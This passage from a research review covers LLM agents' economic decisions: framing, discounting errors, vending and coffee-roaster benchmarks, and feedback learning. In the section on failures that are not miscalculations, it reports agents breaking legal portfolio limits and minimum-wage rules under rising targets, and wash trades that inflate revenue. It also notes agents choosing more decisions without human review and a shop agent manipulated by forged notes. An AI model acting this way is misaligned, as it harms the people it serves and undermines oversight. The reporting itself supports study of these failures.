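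A test with dollars supports this reading. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average payoff to avoid the risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 would give up about 5% at $10 and 15% at $10 million. People also become more cautious as stakes rise, whereas a model that always maximised the average payoff would stay risk-neutral at any stake. GPT-5.6's almost perfect stability in the token game was therefore a poor guide to what it would do with large sums.

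None of these gambles involves a loss, so they don't test whether the newer models still reverse their choices between gains and losses, as GPT-4 did.

Claude Opus 5.5 is an exception to the trend towards steadiness. It refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In one scenario, the model chooses how many decisions it may make without human review. Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% when the sure option was. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, but for a user, the order of the options still largely determined whether the agent answered.

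### Framing in longer tasks

Single questions cannot show whether a framing effect lasts when the agent decides repeatedly. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) tested this with a simulated trading agent that received six requests from another bank, UBS, to trade in a particular direction. Each framing ran for ten episodes. Describing the situation in terms of losses made the agent 15 percentage points more likely to trade as requested.

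Framing had most of its effect on the early requests. At two of them, the agent agreed 75% and 80% of the time under loss framing, compared with 45% and 40% under gain framing. The gap then narrowed by 6.3 points with each further request. The framing may have worn off, or the later requests may have been harder to agree to. The requests always came in the same order, and changing that order would help to tell which.

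Loss wording does not reliably affect decisions in every setting. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested it in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. One version gave the agent money at the start and described the payment as a deduction from it. Neither this nor the other gain-loss wordings consistently improved bidding across four model families, but explaining how the payoffs arise and what the rules reward produced large, consistent improvements.

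In shopping tasks, the length of a description can matter more than its tone. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much extra they would pay for features such as a harbour view. Lengthening the description of the view almost doubled the amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Shortening the description of club access almost halved its value in all three models. A longer description may suggest a better view, which could justify some of the increase, but a fourfold increase is hard to explain that way.

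Sellers could exploit this, though not reliably. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that shop for users. According to Columbia Business School, one round of AI-written edits to a product description significantly raised the product's share of purchases in about a quarter of cases. Most edits had little or no effect, but one mousepad's share rose by more than 20 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer.

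*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of a marketing cue as the extra amount a product can cost and still be chosen. The models responded to some cues and not others. The cues that affected them overlapped only partly between models and did not simply match those that affect people. The models also strongly favoured the first option. One weakness of this measure is that if price has little effect on a model's choices, every cue will appear to have a high value.

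Position effects depend on the agent's set-up as well as the model. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) conclude that position bias varies with how the agent is configured, and that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its place in the list when an agent does the searching.

### The same payoffs in a different story

The largest swings come from experiments that change the whole story around a game. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. The models played four games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs were identical in both stories, but in one the players were chief executives at a business meeting, and in the other they were friends looking for a compromise. The table shows how often each model cooperated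 in the business story and then in the friends story, out of 300 runs each.

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

The friends story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points across all the games and models. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 points as their main result because they shrank every effect by 30% as a stress test. They read the cooperation rates off published charts and ran no new models, so the percentages are approximate. All three models are now old.

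People react to such stories too. In an experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, about two-thirds of participants cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" and about one-third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". GPT-4's cooperation rate shifted in the same direction, but by about three times as much. The comparison is loose because the human experiment changed only the name of the game.

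Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also score robustness from 0, when the story completely reverses a model's play, to 1, when it makes no difference. GPT-3.5 scores highest, but a high score can mean that a model responds to neither the story nor the payoffs. GPT-3.5 defected in most runs of the prisoner's delight under both stories, even though cooperating pays more in that game whatever the other player does. GPT-4 always cooperated in it.

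### When a story carries information

Changing an answer in response to new wording is irrational only if the wording changes nothing relevant to the decision. Even if the payoff table is the same, two friends seeking a compromise may not want the same things as two executives do, or expect the same behaviour from each other.

The games' payoffs help separate these explanations. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays only if the other player is likely to cooperate, so a payoff-maximising agent could reasonably cooperate more with a friend. In snowdrift, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect. An agent that expected more cooperation from a friend and wanted only its own payoff would therefore cooperate less, yet GPT-4's cooperation rate rose from 0% to 99%. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so expecting a friend to cooperate can't justify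 the switch there either. The story must have either changed what GPT-4 was trying to achieve or triggered a habit of cooperating with friends. Changing its goal would be a sensible response to the prompt if the user does care about the friend.

In one scenario from the benchmark of Mikaelson and colleagues, an agent has a stronger reason to let the story affect its choice. The manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a sure return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. The gamble averages 7%, but a pension fund has to meet fixed obligations. Opus 5 cited such obligations when it refused a similar gamble. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in this scenario, although most of the other scenarios did not affect their choices.

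In the scenario about decisions without human review, GPT-5.6 and Gemini calculated which option allowed more independent decisions on average and chose it. Opus 5 answered that it had no reason to maximise its own independence. The prompt doesn't state that more independence is better, so GPT-5.6 and Gemini supplied that goal themselves.

Mikaelson and colleagues isolated the effect of a story by first giving each model gambles without one, with various stakes and spreads. They used the model's choices to predict what it would choose in each of 21 scenarios if only the numbers mattered, and attributed any difference between its predicted and actual choices to the story. The story shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. It shifted the choices of their successors, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, only in the pension scenario.

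The older models usually deviated from expected value for reasons other than an inability to calculate it. GPT-4o stated the expected value in about half of the replies where it chose against it, and most of the other older models did so almost every time. Newer models more often calculated the payoffs without engaging with the scenario. Among replies that chose the higher average payoff, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This makes GPT-5.6 very stable, but a user might prefer the older behaviour when the scenario contains important details.

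After subtracting the effect of the numbers, a researcher still can't tell whether the remainder is bias or good judgement. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) addresses this by using theories of consumer choice to predict the effect in advance. Models choose between a standard and a premium jam with fixed prices and qualities, and the context presents the jam either as an everyday staple or as something to enjoy. The theories predict that presenting it as something to enjoy shifts attention from price to quality, and that the shift is largest when the product could plausibly be seen as either. A model that shifts this way shares a human pattern. But the shift isn't necessarily a mistake, even if the theories predict it correctly, because a shopper who wants a treat has good reason to care more about quality.

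Stating the goal is a more direct control. Shopping experiments often leave the goal open. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), for example, tells its agent to put "the best product" in the cart, so the agent has to decide how much ratings, brand and price should count. Mikaelson and colleagues found that adding "your goal is to maximize" a given quantity caused most of the instability in some scenarios, including one on agricultural policy. The original prompts in those scenarios had left the goal unclear.

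*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University varied the goal and the cost of information separately. Eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information, such as price or package weight. With a vague goal and free information, they chose the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions. When each request carried a simulated cost of $10, that figure fell to 29%, and the models often did not ask for the weight. When the models were explicitly told to find the lowest price per unit of weight, the same charge reduced the figure only from 94% to 83%.

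Spending $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee may cost more than it saves, so the fall from 89% to 29% is not necessarily a serious failure. When the goal is vague, skipping that request is close to Simon's satisficing. The 11-point fall under the explicit goal is better evidence of error, because the agent had been told which comparison the user wanted and still sometimes failed to make it.

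## What calculation errors do agents make, and do they build up?

Finding the cheapest coffee takes one division per product. Saving for retirement or keeping a shop stocked takes longer calculations, and an agent can get these wrong in different ways. It can make an arithmetic slip, such as dividing 121 by 1.21 and getting 110. It can make a formula error, where the arithmetic is correct but the formula doesn't fit the problem. It can also skip the calculation and use a rule of thumb, such as saving a tenth of its income.

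The remedy depends on the type of error. A calculator prevents arithmetic slips but doesn't correct a wrong formula. A rule of thumb may not need a remedy, since Simon's satisficer accepts any rule whose results are good enough.

### How one mistake affects savings

Suppose a household will receive 110 in one year and 121 in two years, and the interest rate is 10%. To find what a payment is worth today, the household divides it by 1.1 once for each year until it arrives, which economists call discounting. The first payment is worth 110/1.1 = 100 today and the second is worth 121/1.1² = 100, for a total of 200. If the household discounts both payments by only one year, it gets 231/1.1 = 210. The division is correct, but the formula is wrong because the second payment arrives in two years.

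Suppose the household wants to spend the same amount today, in one year and in two years, and can borrow at 10% until the money arrives. With 200 it can afford about 73.1 each time, but because it counts on 210, it spends 76.8. If it sticks to this plan, it has only 64.7 left for the final date. The shortfall of 12.1 is the original error of 10 plus two years' interest. If it recalculates after one year, the mistake disappears even if the household still uses the wrong formula, because the only payment still to come really is one year away. It then has to cut spending to 71.0 at each of the two remaining dates.

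The mistake does more damage when new income keeps arriving. Suppose the household gets a new promise of the same two payments every year and immediately spends what it thinks the promise is worth. It overspends by 10 each time. Its savings fall short by 10 after the first year, 21 after the second and 33.1 after the third, because the household also misses out on interest on the money it overspent. After ten years the gap is about 159. A household that corrects the formula after the first year can close the gap by spending 189 instead of 200 in the second year.

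Random slips build up more slowly because they partly cancel out, as the errors in a noisy newsvendor's orders do. If the household misjudged the value by 10 every year but was equally likely to guess too high or too low, its savings after ten years would be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 52. Formula errors don't cancel out, even across a large simulated population, if all the agents run on the same model and use the same wrong formula.

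### Formula errors in models from 2024

Language models have made the discounting mistake in the example. In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on microeconomics problems, mostly in multiple-choice form. They also removed the answer options and checked whether a wrong answer matched the number that a particular mistake would produce. In 36.2% of its wrong answers to problems about spreading consumption over time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discounted two years of income as if all of it arrived after one. The paper gives no such figure for GPT-4o.

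Many other wrong answers came from the Euler equation, the rule that links consumption in successive periods. For the utility function in these problems, it is

*cₜ₊₁ = [β(1 + r)]^(1/γ) · cₜ*,

where *c* is consumption, *r* is the interest rate, *β* is the weight on the next period's utility relative to this period's, and *γ* is risk aversion. A more risk-averse person wants steadier consumption, so a higher *γ* brings the two amounts closer together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a version that ignores risk aversion 11.0% of the time and GPT-4o did so 42.7% of the time, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all answers or only of wrong ones.

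Leaving out the exponent 1/*γ* changes the answer only slightly in a problem from another early experiment. Hao and Xie (2025), in *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, asked five models from 2024 to plan the spending of a middle-aged worker in urban China over a working period and a retirement period. The worker has savings of 141,598 and will earn 958,190 while working and 244,104 in retirement. Interest between the two periods is 48.6%, *β* is 0.818 and *γ* is 2. The best plan is to spend about 726,000 while working and 800,000 in retirement. Without the exponent, these amounts become about 695,000 and 845,000, which are off by 4–6%.

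Most of the models missed by more than that. Hao and Xie ran the problem 16 times per model, with the utility function written out in the prompt.

| Model | Choices within 5% of the optimum | Average deviation from the optimum | Average deviation from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
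| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.6% | 31.4% | 30.7% |

The last column is a useful check because, whatever the worker prefers, a plan that leaves money unspent wastes it and one that exceeds the budget is impossible. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes planned to spend more than the worker had, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama mostly left money unspent.

A calculator would not have prevented many of these errors. In one STEER-ME problem, the task is to find the total demand of 820 urban and 384 suburban shoppers. GPT-4o correctly calculated that one urban shopper would buy 5.416 units and one suburban shopper 2.528, but it added these without multiplying by the number of shoppers in each group and answered 7.944. The right total is about 5,412. When it was given answer options, all in the thousands, it did multiply and answered correctly.

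Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to how an agent will behave in a simulation, where it has to come up with a price or quantity itself. On profit maximisation, GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it could see the options while reasoning and 27.1% when it could not, with 25% expected from guessing. In the correct answers that Raman and colleagues spot-checked, it had tried each option and picked the most profitable. Without any options, no model they tested got more than 10% right. They did not run that version on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that was the most accurate on all 13 topics it took, including some where the others were close to guessing.

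### Rules of thumb in financial advice

Newer models still depart from textbook economics, but mainly by using rules of thumb. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. They had about 1,000 US adults write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each person in each year, they picked a request from someone in a similar situation, updated any figures in it and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model turned the advice into dollar amounts. Those amounts, along with random draws of wages, job losses and investment returns, determined the person's situation the following year. GPT-5.2 never saw its earlier advice, so errors could build up only through the person's finances.

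The economists compared the results with a life-cycle model, which calculates the spending and investment plan that maximises expected lifetime utility. GPT-5.2 recommended round numbers much more often than the model did, and 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. Over 98% of its recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of assets, while almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew so little. These recommendations are in line with a "4% rule" that financial advisers commonly use.

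Recommended spending also followed income closely. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the spending GPT-5.2 recommended fell by a similar percentage, even though these people had savings for such an event. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell.

Choukhmane and colleagues then looked for the preferences that would best explain the advice. For GPT-5.2, the estimated discount factor *β* was 1.034 a year, which means that utility ten years away counts about 40% more than the same utility today. Standard estimates are below 1. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Terra (1.032) and Gemini 3 Flash (1.054) were also above 1. The three models probably recommend regular saving without working out when the person will get to spend the money, since it seems unlikely that they all share such an odd preference. The economists also suggest that GPT-5.2 may set high targets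 because people tend to fall short of them.

Some of these patterns weakened when a more detailed prompt listed the person's finances, stated what returns to expect and asked for professional advice based on life-cycle planning. The estimated *β* fell to 0.990, round numbers became less common, and spending fell less after a job loss. GPT-5.2 could evidently do better than its rules of thumb when the prompt called for it, so the rules don't reflect a fixed limit on its ability to calculate. The economists had also set its reasoning effort to "low", to approximate what most ChatGPT users get.

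The advice also varied between queries. When the economists sent the same request five times, recommended annual spending had a median standard deviation of $3,220. But the advice favoured saving so consistently that people who followed it reached retirement with more than $1 million.

Real savers mostly err in the other direction. In every age group, over 20% of the survey respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas almost everyone who followed the advice had more than that by age 30. The advice is closer to human behaviour in how it neglects rebalancing, which means trading to restore the intended mix of stocks and bonds after prices move. But the models showed about twice as much inertia as is found in data on real households.

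GPT-5.2's response to job loss seems to match people's only in direction. Its recommended spending fell by roughly 50% in the simulation. Choukhmane and colleagues describe this fall as consistent with studies of unemployed people, including one by the economist Jonathan Gruber, but Gruber found in 1997 that food spending fell by only about 7% on average. The simulated job losses may, however, be longer and more severe than typical ones.

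### Losing track over long runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can remember what it has ordered, promised and paid for while running a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, restocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The agent sees only the most recent ones, but it can store notes.

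The models of the time varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, below the starting balance. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, with a low of $369. One person tried the task once, for five hours, and finished with $844, but a single attempt is little evidence of how much people would vary.

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of stock and average sales, and worked out that weekends were busier. In its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine before the goods had arrived. The rules end a run after ten days of unpaid fees, but Claude misread this as ten days without sales. It then declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee continued, tried to contact the FBI.

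The agent's error in these cases was a wrong record of where its goods were and whether the business was still open, not a mistake in arithmetic. Each later decision relied on that record. The failures had no clear relation to when the run outgrew the agent's memory window, so forgetting early messages can't be the whole explanation. Having notes was not enough either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never retrieved it.

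In *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), agents bought supplies, assigned workers to tasks or set prices over 100 periods. Each period was a new chat, but the agents could carry information forward in notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did reasonably well at the easiest level, but none came close to the maximum score at the two harder levels. These results are harder to interpret because the agents had to discover the formulas behind the feedback. A low score could come from poor exploration or poor notes as well as from bad calculation.

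### Simulated businesses in 2026

Later benchmarks made the businesses harder to run. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. *Business Arena* (2026) lists others, including CEO-Bench, in which the agent manages a software company.

In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days. The roaster buys beans from farmers, sells to retailers and competes with another roaster. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The agents could write and run their own programs. The table shows net income over three runs, with each model at its highest reasoning setting.

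| Agent | Average net income | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $3,541 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $773 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $1,424 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $863 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $583 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $869 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $1,021 |
| Rule-based agent | $3,163 | $3,475 |

The rule-based agent followed the same written rules in every run, yet its income varied about as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5's, because the other firms and random events differed between runs. The standard deviations therefore don't measure how consistent each model is. With only three runs per model, the estimates are also very rough.

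The differences in average income came largely from pricing and bargaining. Claude Opus 5.5 had slightly higher revenue than Sonnet 5.5, but kept 24% of it after paying for the goods, while Sonnet kept 52%. On average, Sonnet offered farmers 15% less than their asking price, while the other models offered 2–9% less.

The strongest models also moved much of the routine work out of their own text. GPT-6 Astra issued over half of its business commands through a program, which could accept offers above a minimum price and pay invoices when they were due. Opus 5.5 kept a running memo of debts, due dates and cash forecasts, the kind of record that the failed runs in Vending-Bench lacked. At the lowest reasoning setting, the models stopped writing programs, and six of the eight earned less. The lower setting may have affected their judgement too, so the drop doesn't show how much the programs were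 worth.

Better record-keeping has not solved the problem for larger businesses. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had each of five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, run a network of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than a rule-based agent. Goods take three days to reach the warehouse and expire 30 or 90 days after that. Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, so visiting all 20 every day costs 700 yuan a day, a noticeable expense for a business that starts with 40,000. The arithmetic is easy, but the agent has to coordinate its orders and visits with expiry dates for six months. Shi and colleagues say the agents failed because they chose infeasible actions, managed stock poorly and did not use feedback to improve their policies.

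### Failures that are not miscalculations

An agent's behaviour can also worsen during a run because its incentives change. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested this with the EconSafeBench benchmark. Eight models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.4, managed a portfolio for 30 periods under a legal limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. Their return target rose every ten periods. All eight obeyed the limit for the first ten periods. Once the target was too high to reach legally, they broke the limit in 87.5% of decisions on average.

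The models broke no rules in 30-period control runs with a fixed target, so the length of the run did not cause the violations. The violations also started suddenly, which fits the arrival of the new target better than a build-up of small errors. Models differed in which rules they broke. GPT-5.4 exceeded the portfolio limit in every decision after the target rose, but in a similar test it never paid less than the minimum wage. Qwen3-Max paid less than the minimum wage every time once its cost target required it.

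Some misconduct depends on accurate calculation. When Sugiura and colleagues gave two competing GPT-6 Astra roasters a revenue target of $20,000, the roasters sold each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram. Each booked $30,000 in revenue without doing any real business. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused such trades.

Persuasion, rather than calculation errors, caused the losses in a real shop run by a version of Claude. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* journalists twice talked the agent into cutting all its prices to zero, once with forged board meeting notes. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red.

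### Small models and human numeracy

Frontier models now prove research-level theorems, and agents with access to a computer can check any sum with a program. Arithmetic errors therefore matter mainly for agents without a calculator and for the small, cheap models that researchers use in large simulations. Cost is a strong reason to use these models. In CoffeeBench, one run of the roaster cost about $116 with GPT-6 Astra and $2 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so simulating 1,000 such firms would cost about $116,000 with Astra or $2,100 with Flash.

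Researchers can limit how much errors build up by having the simulation calculate each agent's balance. A slip then affects one decision, and the next decision starts from the correct figure. This doesn't protect against formula errors, though. The household that discounts wrongly would still overspend every year, even if it always knew its exact balance.

Neither STEER-ME nor Hao and Xie's experiment included human participants, so neither directly shows whether these errors resemble human ones. People tend to underestimate compound interest, and Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in 2009 that US households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less. In the discounting example, a person who forgets that interest compounds would divide 121 by 1.2 instead of 1.21 and value the two payments at 200.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake gives 210. Both values are too high, but the model's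 error is about twelve times as large. The human error also becomes serious over longer periods, since 20 years at 10% multiplies a sum by 6.7 with compounding and only by 3 without it.

Hao and Xie used models of different skill to represent people with different levels of education, although they acknowledge that the matching is not yet rigorous. Their weakest model, Llama-3.1-405B, often left much of the worker's money unspent. Stango and Zinman's households made the opposite mistake, so a model that is bad at financial planning does not necessarily behave like people who are bad at it.

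## Do agents learn from repeated feedback as people do?

People often learn little from feedback. In the newsvendor problem they see the result of every order, yet Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people's orders, even those of experienced managers, improved and then levelled off short of the optimum. An agent that learned perfectly would therefore not resemble people. An agent can also match the human average through a different sequence of choices, so a comparison needs both the sequence and the average.

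### Sixty auctions and thirty orders

The auction experiment by Feng and colleagues gave LLM sellers detailed feedback over 60 auctions. Before each auction, the seller was given the number of bidders (1, 4, 7 or 10), its earlier reserve prices and profits, and every past bid that had reached the reserve. The same three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also faced 30 rounds of the newsvendor problem.

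Economic theory gives the best reserve price. The seller receives the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher, and nothing if no bid reaches the reserve. Suppose the seller raises the reserve *r* by a small amount *Δ*. This gains *Δ* if exactly one bidder values the item above *r*, because that bidder pays the reserve. It loses about *r* if the highest valuation lies between *r* and *r + Δ*, because the item then goes unsold. Let *F(r)* be the probability that a bidder's valuation is below *r*, and *f(r)* its density. With *n* bidders, the expected gain is *nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹(1 − F(r))Δ* and the expected loss is *nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹f(r)Δ · r*. At the best reserve they are equal, so

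*1 − F(r) = r · f(r)*.

The terms containing *n* cancel, so the best reserve is the same for one bidder as for ten. The experiment had two possible distributions of valuations between 0 and 100. The best reserve is 100 × (3/4)³, or about 42, for *F(v) = (v/100)^(1/3)*, which makes low valuations common, and about 63 for *F(v) = (v/100)³*, which makes high valuations common. The reported profits of around 33 per round fit only the first distribution, because a seller facing the second would earn about 67 without any reserve. The sample bids in the published instructions, which average 25, also fit the first.

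The models' average reserves of 16 to 23 were far below the best reserve. Their play was mainly steady, though Feng and colleagues describe it as rational and profit-maximising. With the first distribution, a seller who always set a reserve of zero would earn about 33.2 per round on average, and one who always set 42 would earn about 37.7. The models earned between 33.0 and 34.5 and the people 32.8, so neither group gained much from setting a reserve.

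The mistake is clearest in auctions with a single bidder, where the reserve is the seller's only source of income. GPT-4o set an average reserve of 2 in these auctions. A reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 on average and can never earn more than 2, while a reserve of 42 earns about 10.5 on average. Each agent met a single bidder in roughly 15 of its 60 auctions, which was enough to notice how little it was earning. With an average that low, GPT-4o can hardly have corrected its reserve along the way.

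People made a different mistake, raising their average reserve price steadily from 15.5 with one bidder to 39.5 with ten, although the number of bidders should make no difference. The models also raised their reserves between one and four bidders, but then stayed between 20 and 26.

The people's prices also varied much more, with a standard deviation two to three times as large as the models'. Feng and colleagues also measured variety with entropy, *H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)*, where *P(x)* is the share of choices at price *x*. A seller who chooses evenly among eight prices has an entropy of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Entropy was 5.08 bits for people, equivalent to an even choice among about 34 prices. It was 2.92 and 2.96 bits for the two Claude models, or about eight prices, and 1.43 bits for GPT-4o, or fewer than three.

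Entropy could also be high if each seller kept to similar prices but those prices differed between sellers. An August 2025 preprint by Feng and colleagues helps to rule this out because it appears to calculate entropy for each seller separately. Only a quarter of the people were below 2 bits, but the agents rarely exceeded 1.2, so individual people changed their prices far more than individual agents did. The correlation above 0.99 between repeated runs also comes from the preprint; the published version gives only "high correlations". Some of that similarity probably comes from the task, since an agent that reacts to the number of bidders will produce similar sequences whenever the bidders are the same.

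Telling the agents to seek risk raised their prices sharply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average reserve price rose to 41, almost exactly the best reserve, yet its reported profit fell from 34.5 to 23.9. These results are hard to reconcile with the bids described. A fixed reserve between 25 and 60 should earn at least 35, and a reserve of 41 should sell the item about 69% of the time, but the reported rate was 37%. The bids in these runs may have differed from those described, so the drop in profit is weak evidence that the higher prices were a mistake.

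The newsvendor rounds need a similar check. For a unit that costs *c* and sells for *p*, the critical ratio is *(p − c)/p*. When demand is equally likely to be anything up to 300, the best order is therefore

*q\* = 300(p − c)/p*.

GPT-4o ordered 158 units on average with a standard deviation of 21, while people ordered 164 with a standard deviation of 61. The optimal order changed from round to round because price and cost changed, so the clustering near the optimum that Feng and colleagues report doesn't show that GPT-4o ordered well in each round. For example, if the price were always 12 and the cost alternated between 3 and 9, the best orders would alternate between 225 and 75. An agent that always ordered 150 would match their average but be wrong in every round. The published prompt for these runs also contains no past results, so the steadiness of the orders isn't evidence about learning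 from feedback.

In a third version of both tasks, agents received the first half of a person's record and had to continue it. In the preprint, this cut the distance between the agents' and people's reserve prices from 0.62 to 0.31. This distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The published version reports a larger improvement for GPT-4o, from 0.41 to about 0.05, apparently because it pools all sellers, while the preprint compares each agent with its own human counterpart.

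Even the lower figure doesn't show that the agents learned as people do. Each agent wrote its 30 remaining prices in a single reply, with no feedback between them. Shuffling the person's record didn't change the distance. The agents had picked up which prices the person used and how often, so they matched the average and spread. In one published example, the agent missed a person's sudden change of strategy.

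Forecasting demand isolates how strongly an agent reacts to one new result. In an experiment that *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* repeated with LLMs, participants see past demand and forecast the next day's. The smoothing factor *α* is the fraction of the latest forecast error that they add to the next forecast. With a forecast of 100, actual demand of 150 and an *α* of 0.59, the next forecast is about 130. When demand fluctuates around a fixed level, the best *α* is 0, and people's was 0.59. When the level itself keeps moving, the best *α* is 0.94, and people's was 0.89. Like people, all the models overreacted in the first setting and underreacted in the second, but they reacted less than people in both. They therefore forecast better than people when demand was stable and worse when it wasn't.

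### Learning the odds from experience

In the auction, the agents knew roughly how bids were distributed. Psychologists also study decisions from experience, in which participants start with no information about the odds. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave four such tasks to 110 people and to two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between options A and B 100 times, and after each choice saw what both had paid.

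The table shows how often they chose B. The figures for the models come from agents that received the full list of past results with every request.

| Option A | Option B | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | +1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | 71% | 90% | 74% |
| Always 0 | −1 (90%) or +10 (10%) | 28% | 33% | 16% |
| 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, paying in the same rounds as A | 91% | 77% | 96% |
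| 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, paying when A does not | 65% | 53% | 61% |

Most people and most agents chose B in the first task, where it loses 0.1 per round on average, and A in the second, where B gains 0.1, as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. Both people and agents also found the better option more easily in the third task, where B never pays less than A, than in the fourth. By these averages, the models share two well-known human biases.

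The models' sequences of choices were very different from people's. Horowitz and Plonsky compared both with a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round. The models' choices matched this rule 78–91% of the time on average, depending on the model and how it received its history, while people's matched it 67% of the time. The rule produces the first bias without weighing the odds. Since B wins 90% of the rounds in the first task, an agent that copies the last winner will choose B about 90% of the time, as GPT-4o mini did.

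The models and people differed most clearly after a rare event. After B lost 10, the models mostly avoided it in the next round, but one round later the loss no longer seemed to affect their choices. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss, then gradually became more cautious, as if another loss were due. Earlier research attributes this to people looking for patterns in the results, even where there are none.

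Surprises also made people switch in either direction. Among people who had avoided B in the first task, 48% chose it after seeing it pay 1, and 58% chose it after seeing it lose 10. None of the models did this. So the models matched people only in averages in this experiment, which illustrates the warning in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* that similar choices do not by themselves show that humans and models share a mechanism.

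The agents with the full list could have calculated which option had paid more on average, but their choices show little sign that they did, except for Gemini's in the third task. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models trained to predict the next word may treat distant results as irrelevant, but they did not test this explanation. Newer models that reason before answering may well do the calculation.

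*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how models choose between gambles when the odds are stated and when they see only a list of past outcomes. The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational, and the format affected the choices of both. People show a similar gap. However, the models read a finished list, so they never faced the results of their own earlier choices.

### Exploring unknown options

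Learning is harder when an agent sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Researchers call this a bandit task, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The agent has to divide its rounds between exploiting the option that looks best and exploring others that might be better.

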